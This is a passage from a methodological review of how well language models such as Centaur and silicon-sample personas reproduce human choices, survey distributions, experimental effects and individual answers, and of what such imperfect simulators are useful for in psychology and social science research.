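Past choices contribute most to prediction in bandit experiments. In ten of the twelve, Centaur keeps between about half and nine-tenths of its lead when the payoffs are hidden. In the drifting bandit, hiding the payoffs makes no further difference once the instructions are removed. This may help explain why Centaur predicted choices well on the reversal and horizon tasks but, as Namazova and colleagues showed, behaved unlike the learner or the people it was predicting when it played by itself. If past choices supply most of the available accuracy, training puts only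 weak pressure on a model to respond to payoffs correctly.

Hiding the instructions and payoffs in the drifting bandit raises Centaur's prediction loss by 0.13 nats per choice, or 13 nats over 100 choices. Whole sessions simulated by a model without this information would therefore differ greatly from human ones.

### What a deletion can show

A model may score worse after a deletion because it has lost useful information or because the strange new text disrupts its predictions. In the subway experiment, participants navigate between stations, and the instructions explain which key goes north. Centaur did worse with only the instructions missing (1.46) than with nearly everything missing (1.30), perhaps because it treated the remaining trials as some other task. Oh and Gobet found four clear reversals of this kind and suggest that a placeholder like "some points" may act as a real stimulus.

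*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* distinguishes these removals at test time from training a new model on the choices alone. Because the new model has seen prompts of that kind before, it would probably predict better than Centaur does from a stripped transcript. Centaur's choices-only scores are therefore best read as a minimum for how much past choices reveal. Retraining can show what information the choices contain, but not whether Centaur was using it.

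The small loss from deleting instructions may arise because the model can identify a familiar experiment from the wording of its trials. Participants in the same experiment usually get much the same instructions, so a model trained on thousands of gardening trials can predict choices well without a statement that the aim is to plant trees that grow well. Both Liu and Ding's results and Oh and Gobet's indicate that Centaur makes little use of instructions in familiar experiments. Neither set of tests covers a new experiment, where the instructions may be the only information about what the keys do and what the participant is trying to achieve.

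### Shuffling the trials

Oh and Gobet also tested whether their fine-tuned models use the order of earlier trials only when it matters. They shuffled the preceding trials 50 times for each prediction and measured how much the choice probabilities varied.

In one experiment, 768 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The triplets were independent and there was no feedback, so the order of the earlier triplets should make no difference, and changing it barely affected the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other experiment, 1,295 people chose between sooner and later payments, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Order should matter in this case, and it did affect the models' predictions.

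This is good evidence that the models don't look for sequential patterns everywhere. It is weaker evidence that they understand the structure of the odd-one-out task, because a model that ignored the earlier triplets would pass the test just as easily. The evidence also comes from only two experiments. Oh and Gobet found only one suitable task with independent trials, since trials in most of Psych-101 depend on each other to some extent.

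The stimuli in a transcript can't always be separated cleanly from the choices. In the payments experiment, the offers reveal the earlier answers, so deleting the choices would still leave much of the choice history in the stimuli.

### Sensitivity to text and sensitivity to meaning

A model whose predictions depend on the stimuli may still not respond to the features that matter to people. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examines models that predict human behaviour from written descriptions of a task. It focuses on embedding-based regression, which fits a statistical model to the numbers a language model uses to represent a text. The first CENTaUR worked similarly.

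Schlegelmilch and Dome found that such models often pick up accidental patterns and fail under new experimental conditions, sometimes predicting the reverse of the true relationship. For example, if the more severe cases in a study of medical judgement happen to have longer descriptions, a model could learn to associate length with severity. It would pass a test on held-out cases from the same study, because those cases share the pattern, but it would misjudge a mild case with a long description. Schlegelmilch and Dome warn that standard validation misses this kind of failure. The warning also applies to Centaur's main test, which held out people but kept the experiments the same. However, their result does not establish how often Centaur makes such errors.

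*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur more directly. The researchers took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and altered the meaning of each by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him", and a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners. Usable ratings came from 374 Americans, each of whom rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Centaur, Llama and two OpenAI models rated both sets.

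Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.61 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and Llama's by 1.18. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, one of the OpenAI models, moved by only 0.42. When "shaving" the elder replaced "shaming" him, GPT-4o-mini's rating went from −3.90 to −3.82, while people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48.

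The results for Centaur are more mixed than those for the OpenAI models. Its ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate test, the relationship between original and reworded ratings did differ between Centaur and people (p = 0.003).

Centaur's ratings of the *original* scenarios correlated at 0.56 with people's ratings of the reworded ones. When Centaur rated the reworded scenarios, the correlation rose only to 0.61. The rewording changed Centaur's ratings but did not bring them much closer to people's.

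Schröder and colleagues attribute this to models generalising by similarity of text rather than meaning. That fits the pattern, but Centaur may also have had little relevant information to draw on, because some of the scenarios were odd, such as blocking one's wife from leaving Earth or helping a neighbour paint his dog. The shortcut of predicting from past choices cannot explain the result, because each scenario was a separate judgement. Fine-tuning on human choices seems neither to have caused the problem nor to have fixed it, because Centaur and Llama behaved almost alike.

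Researchers often isolate the effect of one idea by comparing two versions of a text that differ in a few words. In Schröder and colleagues' data, such rewording changed Centaur's answers 43 percent less on average than it changed people's, and the scenarios where Centaur's answers changed were often different from those where people's did.

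## Simulated survey respondents: averages, spread and individuals

Schröder and colleagues mostly compared average ratings. Researchers can also compare a silicon sample with real respondents on the spread of answers, the correlations between answers, and each individual's answer. A sample can match real respondents on some of these four measures but not others, so saying that a model "reproduces" a survey means little without specifying which ones it matches.

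### Four targets

Suppose 100 people rate a proposed tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and a model simulates 100 respondents answering the same question.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.61 |
| Simulated respondents | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.71 |

The simulated average is exactly right, even though the simulated respondents are lukewarm and 60 percent of the real ones hold a strong view. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.60, meaning that 60 percent of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution.

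The narrow spread would also lead anyone who used it to plan an experiment to recruit too few people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point change in the average, a researcher needs about 163 people per group if the standard deviation is 1.61, but about 31 if it is 0.71.

A sample with the right spread can still miss the other targets. Shuffling the 100 real answers among the same 100 people preserves the average and the spread, but it removes the connection between a person's answer about the tax and their other answers. Shuffling whole questionnaires, so that each person receives somebody else's complete set, also preserves the correlations between answers, but only about 24 percent of people end up with the same answer they gave to the tax question. A model could therefore hit the first three targets with no information about any particular person.

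### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Researchers commonly get survey results from a language model in three ways. They can ask it for an estimate, such as the percentage of Democrats who would choose each answer. They can give it the survey question and read off the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. Or they can sample one answer per persona, which is the usual silicon-sample method. For a single prompt, reading off the probabilities and sampling many answers at temperature 1 should agree in the long run. Asking for an estimate is a different task, because the model describes the answers without producing any.

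In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these approaches on the same questions. They used 100 contentious questions from American opinion surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats or women, by stating percentages, through their answer probabilities, or with a string of 30 answers. The string differs slightly from the silicon-sample method because all 30 answers come from one prompt, but both require the model to produce answers.

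The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers (lower is better). Giving every answer an equal share scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | Not listed |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | Not listed |
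| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All five models were better at describing how people answered than at producing those answers themselves. Their answer probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, partly because they put most of the probability on one or two options.

A simpler test shows that missing information is not the only cause. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to heads and tails were far from the stated bias. It came much closer when it stated the distribution or wrote out 30 flips. This resembles the post-trained model that correctly described a 70–30 split and then gave the same answer in all 200 calls.

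Sampling noise may explain part of the gap between stating percentages and writing a string. Even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would score 0.115. If this noise combines with a model's existing error as independent errors do, 30 random draws from GPT-4's own stated percentages would score about √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.256. That would explain roughly half of GPT-4's gap but little more than a quarter of Opus's.

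The models in the comparison were post-trained as assistants, so base models, or models fine-tuned on human choices, might not give such poor answer probabilities. Adjusting the temperature improved GPT-4's score from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469.

When a model has a large gap, Meister and colleagues recommend asking it for the percentages and drawing the answers with a separate random sampler. This corrects the spread of answers to a single question. But if the sampler handles each question separately, the correlations between answers within each group disappear, as they do when the answers to the tax question are shuffled.

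Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess how other groups had answered the two American sets of questions. The workers' guesses scored 0.250, and GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204. Meister and colleagues did not find this encouraging, since people are known to misjudge the opinions of the opposing party, and nobody would accept such guesses in place of a survey. All the models except GPT-3.5 improved when the prompt included actual results from five similar questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may guess better.

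### Predicting the effects of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to see different messages and compare the average answers. Only the averages matter for this comparison, and an error that is the same in every condition cancels out. A simulation can therefore predict an effect well even if its respondents are unrealistic in other ways.

The largest test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, began as a working paper. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond to each experiment's materials, and took the difference in simulated responses between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, matching or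 surpassing the accuracy of human forecasters.

*Nature* published the final version, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in 2026. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not simply have memorised the results.

Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the real effects. A campaign could still use those predictions to choose the most persuasive message, but a researcher who used them to decide how many people to recruit would recruit far too few.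 The shortfall is even larger if the simulated answers also vary too little. In the tax example, doubling the effect and using the simulated standard deviation reduces the calculated group size from 163 people to about 8.

A correlation pooled over many experiments also rises when a model can distinguish experiments with large effects from those with small ones, which is easier than ranking similar messages within one experiment. The *Nature* study included a second archive of 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments). Correlations there were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This favours using the model alongside human forecasters.

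### Fine-tuning on survey experiments

GPT-4 had no special training for these predictions. The most direct attempt to improve on prompting is the Socrates models, which were fine-tuned on a dataset called SocSci210. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built the dataset from 210 American experiments with 400,491 participants and 2.9 million responses. An AI agent converted each study's data into a common format containing a participant's demographic details, the experimental material, the question and the recorded answer.

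The team then fine-tuned two post-trained models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. As with Centaur, the main form of training lowered the NLL of the human answers. Another form trained the model to prefer a participant's real answer to a different answer that someone with another demographic profile had given to the same question.

For the hardest test, the team trained on 170 studies and predicted answers in the other 40. They compared the spread of answers using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions in the tax example are 0.225 apart. Individual accuracy is 100 percent minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's length.

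| Model, on unseen studies | Distance from human distribution | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of every answer | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on contrasting pairs | 0.181 | 74.0% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on human answers | 0.151 | 69.5% |

Fine-tuning on human answers reduced Qwen's distance by 26 percent, based on the scores in the table, though an abstract by Kolluri and colleagues in the conference proceedings gives 36 percent. The untuned model was a weak baseline, doing no better than giving every answer an equal chance. Compared with GPT-4o given five example answers, which is a stronger baseline, the improvement is about 6 percent.

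While the distribution improved, individual accuracy fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Kolluri and colleagues give a statistical explanation. If the answers of people with the same demographic profile follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a model that always guesses the middle misses by 0.80σ on average. A model that draws its answers from the correct curve misses by 1.13σ, because its answer varies as well as the person's. A perfect simulation of the group therefore has a 41 percent larger individual error than a model that gives everyone the middle answer.

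If a model gives probabilities, a researcher can take the middle of the distribution as the best guess about one person, or draw from the distribution to get a realistic sample. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids the conflict between these two uses because it scores the probabilities themselves, whereas a score based on single answers favors models whose answers don't reflect their uncertainty.

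Kolluri and colleagues estimated the best achievable distance by repeatedly resampling the human data and comparing each resample with the original. They got 0.125, not far below the fine-tuned Qwen's 0.151, but this benchmark seems lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, resampling n people can move the distribution by at most 0.5/√n on average, so a distance of 0.125 implies groups of about 16 people or fewer. The studies average 1,907 participants and fewer than six conditions each, and with 300 people in a condition, resampling would move the distribution by less than 0.03 on average. Unless the test used very small groups, the model has more room for improvement than the benchmark suggests.

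Fine-tuning helped most when the test material was close to the training material. When the team held out some experimental conditions but trained on others from the same studies, the distance for the best version of Llama fell from 0.219 to 0.063. When they held out some of the questions instead, it fell from 0.224 to 0.114. Researchers can therefore expect a better simulation when they have already asked a question in several experiments than when the question is new. The benefit of adding participants from the same study levelled off once the training data included about 10 percent of them.

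Be.FM, another model fine-tuned on human behaviour, draws on a broader mix of sources than SocSci210 but covers far fewer topics. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its data include 17,667 people's answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire, records of 68,790 people playing six economic games, and 2,703 abstracts of behavioural science papers. The personality answers make up about 91 percent of the data points. SocSci210's participants are all American, and its questions all have fixed answer options.

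Researchers with a small pilot survey also have to choose between prompting, fine-tuning and rectification, which corrects an estimate from simulated answers with a small set of real ones. *Beyond the Mean*, from 2026, compared the three using a survey on COVID-19 misinformation. It scored each method on marginal fidelity (the distribution of answers), structural fidelity (the relationships between predictors and outcomes) and individual fidelity (agreement with each respondent). Fine-tuning was best on nearly all of these measures. The best version used low-rank adapters like Centaur's, plus a small added network that chooses among the answer options directly instead of writing text.

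This is encouraging because most evaluations leave out structural fidelity. Survey researchers often care less about how many people believe a false claim than about whether belief rises with age or falls with trust in doctors. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by James Bisbee and colleagues that regression coefficients from synthetic data differed from those in human data. An analyst using the synthetic answers could have been wrong about who holds an opinion even if the average was right.

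### From group averages to one person's answers

To predict individuals, a model needs information that distinguishes one person from others with the same demographic profile. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested how much a person's other answers help. They used a survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the January 2024 elections. For each respondent, the models received five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, and had to predict the answers to 14 others. The prompt also gave the percentage of the population choosing each answer, so the models didn't have to guess the overall split.

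Ku and colleagues included two conventional statistical models in the comparison, each trained on about 960 respondents at a time. The logistic regression used only demographics, while the random forest, which combines many decision trees, used demographics and the 28 answers. The last column divides the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so 1 means the predictions are as spread out as the real answers.

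| Method | Exact matches | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | None |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest, demographics and answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

Even for a model trained on the same population, demographics improved accuracy here by only 0.4 percentage points over giving everyone the most common answer. Similarly, on Psych-201, personal facts barely improved predictions of individual choices. A persona that lists someone's age, sex and education can't identify their opinions if those facts don't determine them.

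Ku and colleagues stress that Qwen, without any training on the survey, came within about six points of the random forest, reaching roughly 90 percent of its accuracy. But always guessing the most common answer to each question would achieve most of that accuracy. Qwen scored 5.5 points above that baseline and the random forest scored 11.7 points above it, so Qwen achieved a little less than half of the improvement that the random forest gained from respondents' other answers.

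The random forest's narrow spread shows that this problem isn't specific to language models. If a method's guess for each person minimizes the expected squared error, the ratio of the guesses' spread to the human spread equals their correlation with the real answers. Guesses with a correlation of 0.5 will therefore have half the human spread. These guesses leave out the uncertainty about each person's answer. Drawing from that person's answer probabilities would restore it, provided that the probabilities were right. Separately, sampling at a low temperature narrows the spread, as does post-training that makes a model overconfident.

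An average relative spread near 1 can also hide the fact that the language models' answers vary too little on some questions and too much on others. On whether Taiwan should have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections, the models' relative spread ranged from 0.32 to 0.46, so their answers varied less than people's. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the relative spread was 1.24 for gpt-oss and 1.12 for Qwen, so their answers varied more.

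The models also did worst on the independence question, matching 23.3 percent of answers on average, compared with 56.1 percent for the random forest. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes language models hedge on such a sensitive topic. But if hedging means choosing answers near the middle of the scale, it should have narrowed the spread, and two of the three models gave answers that were too spread out. They may instead have inferred too extreme a position from each person's party and other views.

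More detailed information about a person seems to help. Wang cites a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built simulated respondents from interviews or from people's own survey answers. These respondents matched people's answers 82 to 86 percent as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. This measure sensibly allows for human inconsistency, but the result should be compared with a baseline. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, and the most common answer is right 46.6 percent of the time, as in Taiwan, then giving everyone that answer would score 58 percent.

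Companies and researchers call such models digital twins. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* defines them as language models augmented with rich personal information to simulate specific individuals. It explains that they are appealing because a sample of different twins should recover the variety that a general model lacks. The title refers to five systematic distortions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reported that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent. Giving each simulated respondent a different persona makes the answers more varied, but this variation helps predict individuals only if it matches the differences between real people.

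### Errors that depend on the group

An accurate national average can hide large errors about the groups within it, as in Meister and colleagues' book ratings. Models answering as Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a book 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats in the study. They said "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats. The models exaggerated a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers, and giving the models real results from similar questions greatly reduced the error.

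The direction of such errors varies between surveys. In the *Nature* study of experimental effects, accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) simulated respondents to a face-to-face survey of 1,482 Chileans and found the closest match among people aged 45 to 59. Accuracy also varied by question. It exceeded 90 percent on items about trust in institutions but was much lower in an initial test on the state of the economy. When most people agree, a model can achieve high accuracy by always giving the majority answer.

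Fine-tuning reduces these errors but leaves them unequal across groups. Training Llama on SocSci210 improved its match to demographic groups' answers by an average of 28.5 percent. The difference between the groups with the best and worst matches shrank by only 10.6 percent, so the gap became larger relative to the remaining error. A pollster using the model would get better results for most groups, but would still need real respondents to learn which groups it represents badly.

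Wang's own study tested whether personas reproduce differences between countries. It used 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Two small post-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, received up to 20 facts about each respondent. The models answered as the person in one set of prompts and predicted the person's answer in another.

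When Qwen's prompt contained only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.03 across the questions. Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further facts, such as education, income and political orientation, did not consistently help. Wang concludes that the models apply a general assumption about each country and do not adjust it for details about the respondent.

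Some of the country rankings were reversed. Most prompts gave the answer scale only as a range of numbers, and on some questions a higher number meant a less favourable answer. Naming the two ends of the scale in words corrected the ranking. The model had the relevant information about the countries but attached it to the wrong end of the scale. A researcher without human data could not have noticed the error.

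Predictions of individuals within each country were close to useless in every condition, whether the model answered as the person or predicted the person's answer. The study was large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.02 when Wang pooled the results, so too little data doesn't explain the failure. The models were small, and a stronger one might do better. For country averages, a simpler method that used no language model, averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, gave more accurate estimates than any version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well.

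## What an imperfect simulator can be used for

A simulation that is too inaccurate to estimate a country's average opinion can still be good enough for other work, depending on how its errors affect the result. A researcher who uses a model to look for gaps in a theory can check whatever turns up against people's real choices. But if the researcher reports a simulated average as a fact about people, the model's errors become errors in the result. Choosing between theories and planning experiments fall between these two cases.

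### Finding what a theory misses

Psychologists often improve a theory by looking at the choices it predicts worst. In a large dataset, though, the worst misses are often noise. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposed comparing the theory with a strong predictor instead of with the raw data. A choice that neither can predict may be noise, but if the predictor gets a choice right and the theory gets it wrong, the theory is probably missing something.

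Let f be the true probability of a choice, g the theory's prediction and y the observed share of people who made the choice. The average squared gap between theory and data is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. Using a predictor in place of y replaces the noise with the predictor's own errors, which helps if those errors are smaller. Suppose 80 percent of people would choose A, and 20 people have faced the problem. The observed share will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, so a predictor that is off by 5 is a better guide. With 400 people the observed share would be off by only 2 points, and the data would be the better guide.

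Agrawal and his co-authors compared the predictions of a simple choice model and a neural network with 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The choice model made its largest error on a dilemma with four humans on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 participants chose to kill the humans. The choice model had predicted 11.5 percent and the neural network 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent of participants made that choice. Sampling error can't produce a gap that large with 649 people, so the record is probably faulty, and a theorist who trusted it would have tried to explain a strong preference for pets that participants probably didn't have.

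The largest gaps between the choice model and the network were more useful, and came in dilemmas between humans crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. Most participants spared the humans, but the choice model often did not, because its penalties for jaywalking and for swerving added up. The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, then others like it. After four rounds, the choice model's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's. The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments on effects found this way. In one, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals less often than other humans in all 18 comparisons.

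The method normally needs a huge dataset to train the predictor. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur as the predictor for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Participants chose between two products rated by four experts, and they knew how reliable each expert was, from 90 percent down to 60 percent.

The team first gave transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people count the approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule fit better than the three strategies in the original study, with an Akaike information criterion (AIC, where lower is better) of 181.7. But Centaur's AIC was 72.5, which means much of what the rule missed was predictable.

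The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer approvals but the support of a more reliable expert. In one, experts 1 and 4 approved of product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 approved of product B. Counting favours B by three to two, but the participant chose A. The team therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average:

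score = σ × (reliability score) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

The reliability score weights the four experts' approvals by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1.125 and B gets 0.875. A has the higher overall score for any participant whose σ is above 0.8. This model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and a psychologist can see what each parameter does.

The difference of 0.8 between the model and Centaur means little, because the team used only participants outside Centaur's training data, probably ten people or fewer, and scored the repaired model on the same choices that had exposed the gap. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) later automated the procedure on the same experiment, with a language model rewriting the theory after each comparison. After five rounds the average AIC was 80.72 and the best was 71.73, though the best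 of thirty runs will look good partly by luck.

Data from new participants give the combined rule better support. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports choices from 250 people in ten new experiments of the same kind. Its system, AutoCog, arrived at a closely related rule, in which people differ in how much they exaggerate or flatten the differences in reliability between experts.

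In the product-ratings case, Centaur only had to predict real people's choices, so the failures it shows when it plays sequential tasks on its own could not arise. Centaur could still predict a choice from a participant's habits, and a theorist could mistake the habit for a missing principle. That is unlikely here, because Centaur predicts no better than chance in this experiment when its prompt omits the ratings.

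### Choosing between theories

AutoCog automates the cycle of testing and revising theories. It starts with two rival theories written as short programs. In each cycle, language-model agents design experiments for which the theories predict different choices, collect choices, decide which theory did worse and rewrite it. Jagadish and colleagues ran AutoCog with human participants. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026) ran it for 25 cycles with Centaur as the only participant.

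The task was again to choose between two products, but the experts now gave numerical ratings. The starting theories were two well-known heuristics. Take-the-best follows the most reliable expert who rates the products differently. Tallying counts how many experts prefer each product. Both ignore how large the differences between ratings are.

The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with human participants. For each pair of products, they squared the difference between the share of people who chose the second product and the share the theory predicted. The last column of the table gives the square root of the average squared difference, in percentage points.

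| Theory | Origin | Error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallying | Starting heuristic | 0.161 | 40 |
| Take-the-best | Starting heuristic | 0.110 | 33 |
| Contextual relative advantage | Loop run on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 |
| Relative contextual salience | Loop run on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 |
| Diminishing returns | Loop run on people | 0.018 | 13 |
| Satisfactory or not | Loop run on people | 0.018 | 13 |

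In the better of the two Centaur theories, a person consults experts in order of reliability and stops when one shows a large enough difference relative to the others. If none does, the person adds up all the ratings, weighted by reliability. This theory did almost as well as the theories found with people, even though those were developed on these same ten experiments. No theory could have reached zero error, because with 25 people per experiment, chance differences between samples can contribute up to 0.01.

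How much Centaur contributed is less clear. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model whose training data presumably included a great deal of psychology, and a comparison with two crude heuristics can't separate the effect of that knowledge from what Centaur's choices added. Jagadish and colleagues do provide evidence that the data matter. When they ran AutoCog on choices generated by rules that no psychologist would propose for this task, such as strictly alternating between the two options, it usually recovered the rule. For two of the odder rules, it needed twenty cycles instead of five.

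*Sparks* argues that the loop worked because choosing between theories requires less accuracy from a simulator than estimating a quantity does. Suppose 70 percent of people choose product B and Centaur predicts 62 percent. If one theory predicts 80 percent and its rival 30, the human and simulated data both favour the first, despite Centaur's 8-point error. If the theories predict 72 and 64 percent, the human data favour the first and the simulated data favour the second. The same simulator is therefore good enough early in the search, when the theories' predictions are far apart, but misleading later, when they are close together.

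The paper gives three reasons why this task suited Centaur: the task closely resembles the experiment with yes-or-no ratings in Centaur's training data, it provides no feedback from which the model could learn the correct answers, and its trials are independent. None of these conditions holds for card sorting, where Centaur did badly.

The loop can't distinguish a theory of Centaur from a theory of people, so if Centaur has a quirk that people lack, the loop will select a theory that captures it. The paper therefore recommends running the early cycles on Centaur and switching to people once the theories' predictions converge or the experiments move too far from Centaur's training data. The whole run took about 24 hours on one processor, so little computing time is lost even if data from people later contradict the result.

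Jagadish and colleagues tested the diminishing-returns theory in a preregistered study with new participants. The theory holds that going from 0 to 1 on an expert's scale matters more than going from 4 to 5, which neither starting heuristic implies. People chose the product with the advantage at the low end 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two steps counted equally. The evidence was less clear for a related prediction, that raising all the ratings by the same amount would weaken people's preferences. The difference was only 2.9 percentage points, and its 95 percent confidence interval included zero. *Sparks* tested its own theories on existing data, which is a weaker test than confirming a new prediction.

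### Planning an experiment

A simulator doesn't need to be very accurate to help with some parts of planning an experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to check draft questions before people see them. It looks in the models' written reasoning for signs that some demographic groups might read a question differently from others. The reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it is still useful if it suggests a misreading that a person might share. If the suggestion is wrong, the researcher loses only a little time rewording the question.

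Simulated data can also test how an analysis plan performs when its assumptions fail, and the data don't need to be realistic for this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) suggests generating data that deliberately break the plan's assumptions, for example about how participants will use the response scale.

Using simulations to decide which effects are worth studying is riskier. Hullman and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Ziyan Cui and colleagues, who had language models repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, screening for significance would be useless. Of 100 candidate effects, 10 of them real, it would pass about 8 real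 effects and 75 false ones, so the share of real effects would stay at about 10 percent.

Ranking designs by simulated effect size is more promising, since GPT-4's predicted effects correlated well with real ones in survey experiments. Small effects, which are common in social science, are harder to predict. In four simulated social interactions that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two errors were among the smaller effects.

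Choosing a sample size also requires the right magnitudes. The number of people needed is proportional to (s / d)², where d is the size of the effect and s is the standard deviation of the answers. GPT-4 exaggerates effects, and the answers in many silicon samples have too narrow a spread. Both errors would make the recommended sample far too small.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites work by James Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers varied so little that a standard formula gave a "wildly optimistic" sample size. The paper adds that repeated answers from the same model are not independent observations, so generating thousands more doesn't solve the problem.

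The evidence on survey models may not apply to Centaur, whose simulated scores on the horizon task varied almost exactly as much as human scores. Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to estimate how many participants an experiment needs, but the *Nature* paper doesn't test the idea. The estimate could also be too high. In Namazova and colleagues' simulations, Centaur did not show the horizon effect, so a researcher using it to plan that experiment might have concluded that no affordable sample would detect an effect that was visible in 31 people.

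A direct test would take published experiments, have a model recommend sample sizes without seeing the results, and compare those with the sizes needed based on the human data. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) provides much of what this test needs, since it rebuilds published studies to run simulated participants through the same design and analyze their responses with the same statistical tests. Without such evidence, it is safer to estimate the spread from earlier human studies, decide on the smallest effect worth detecting, and use the simulation only to compare designs.

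### Estimating a quantity

When a simulated estimate replaces a human study, there is no later experiment to reveal its errors. Accuracy on individual answers doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose a model overstates Democrats' donations by $2 and understates Republicans' by $2. With equal numbers of each, its average donation is right, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $4. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but a regression estimate based on those labels was off by about 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

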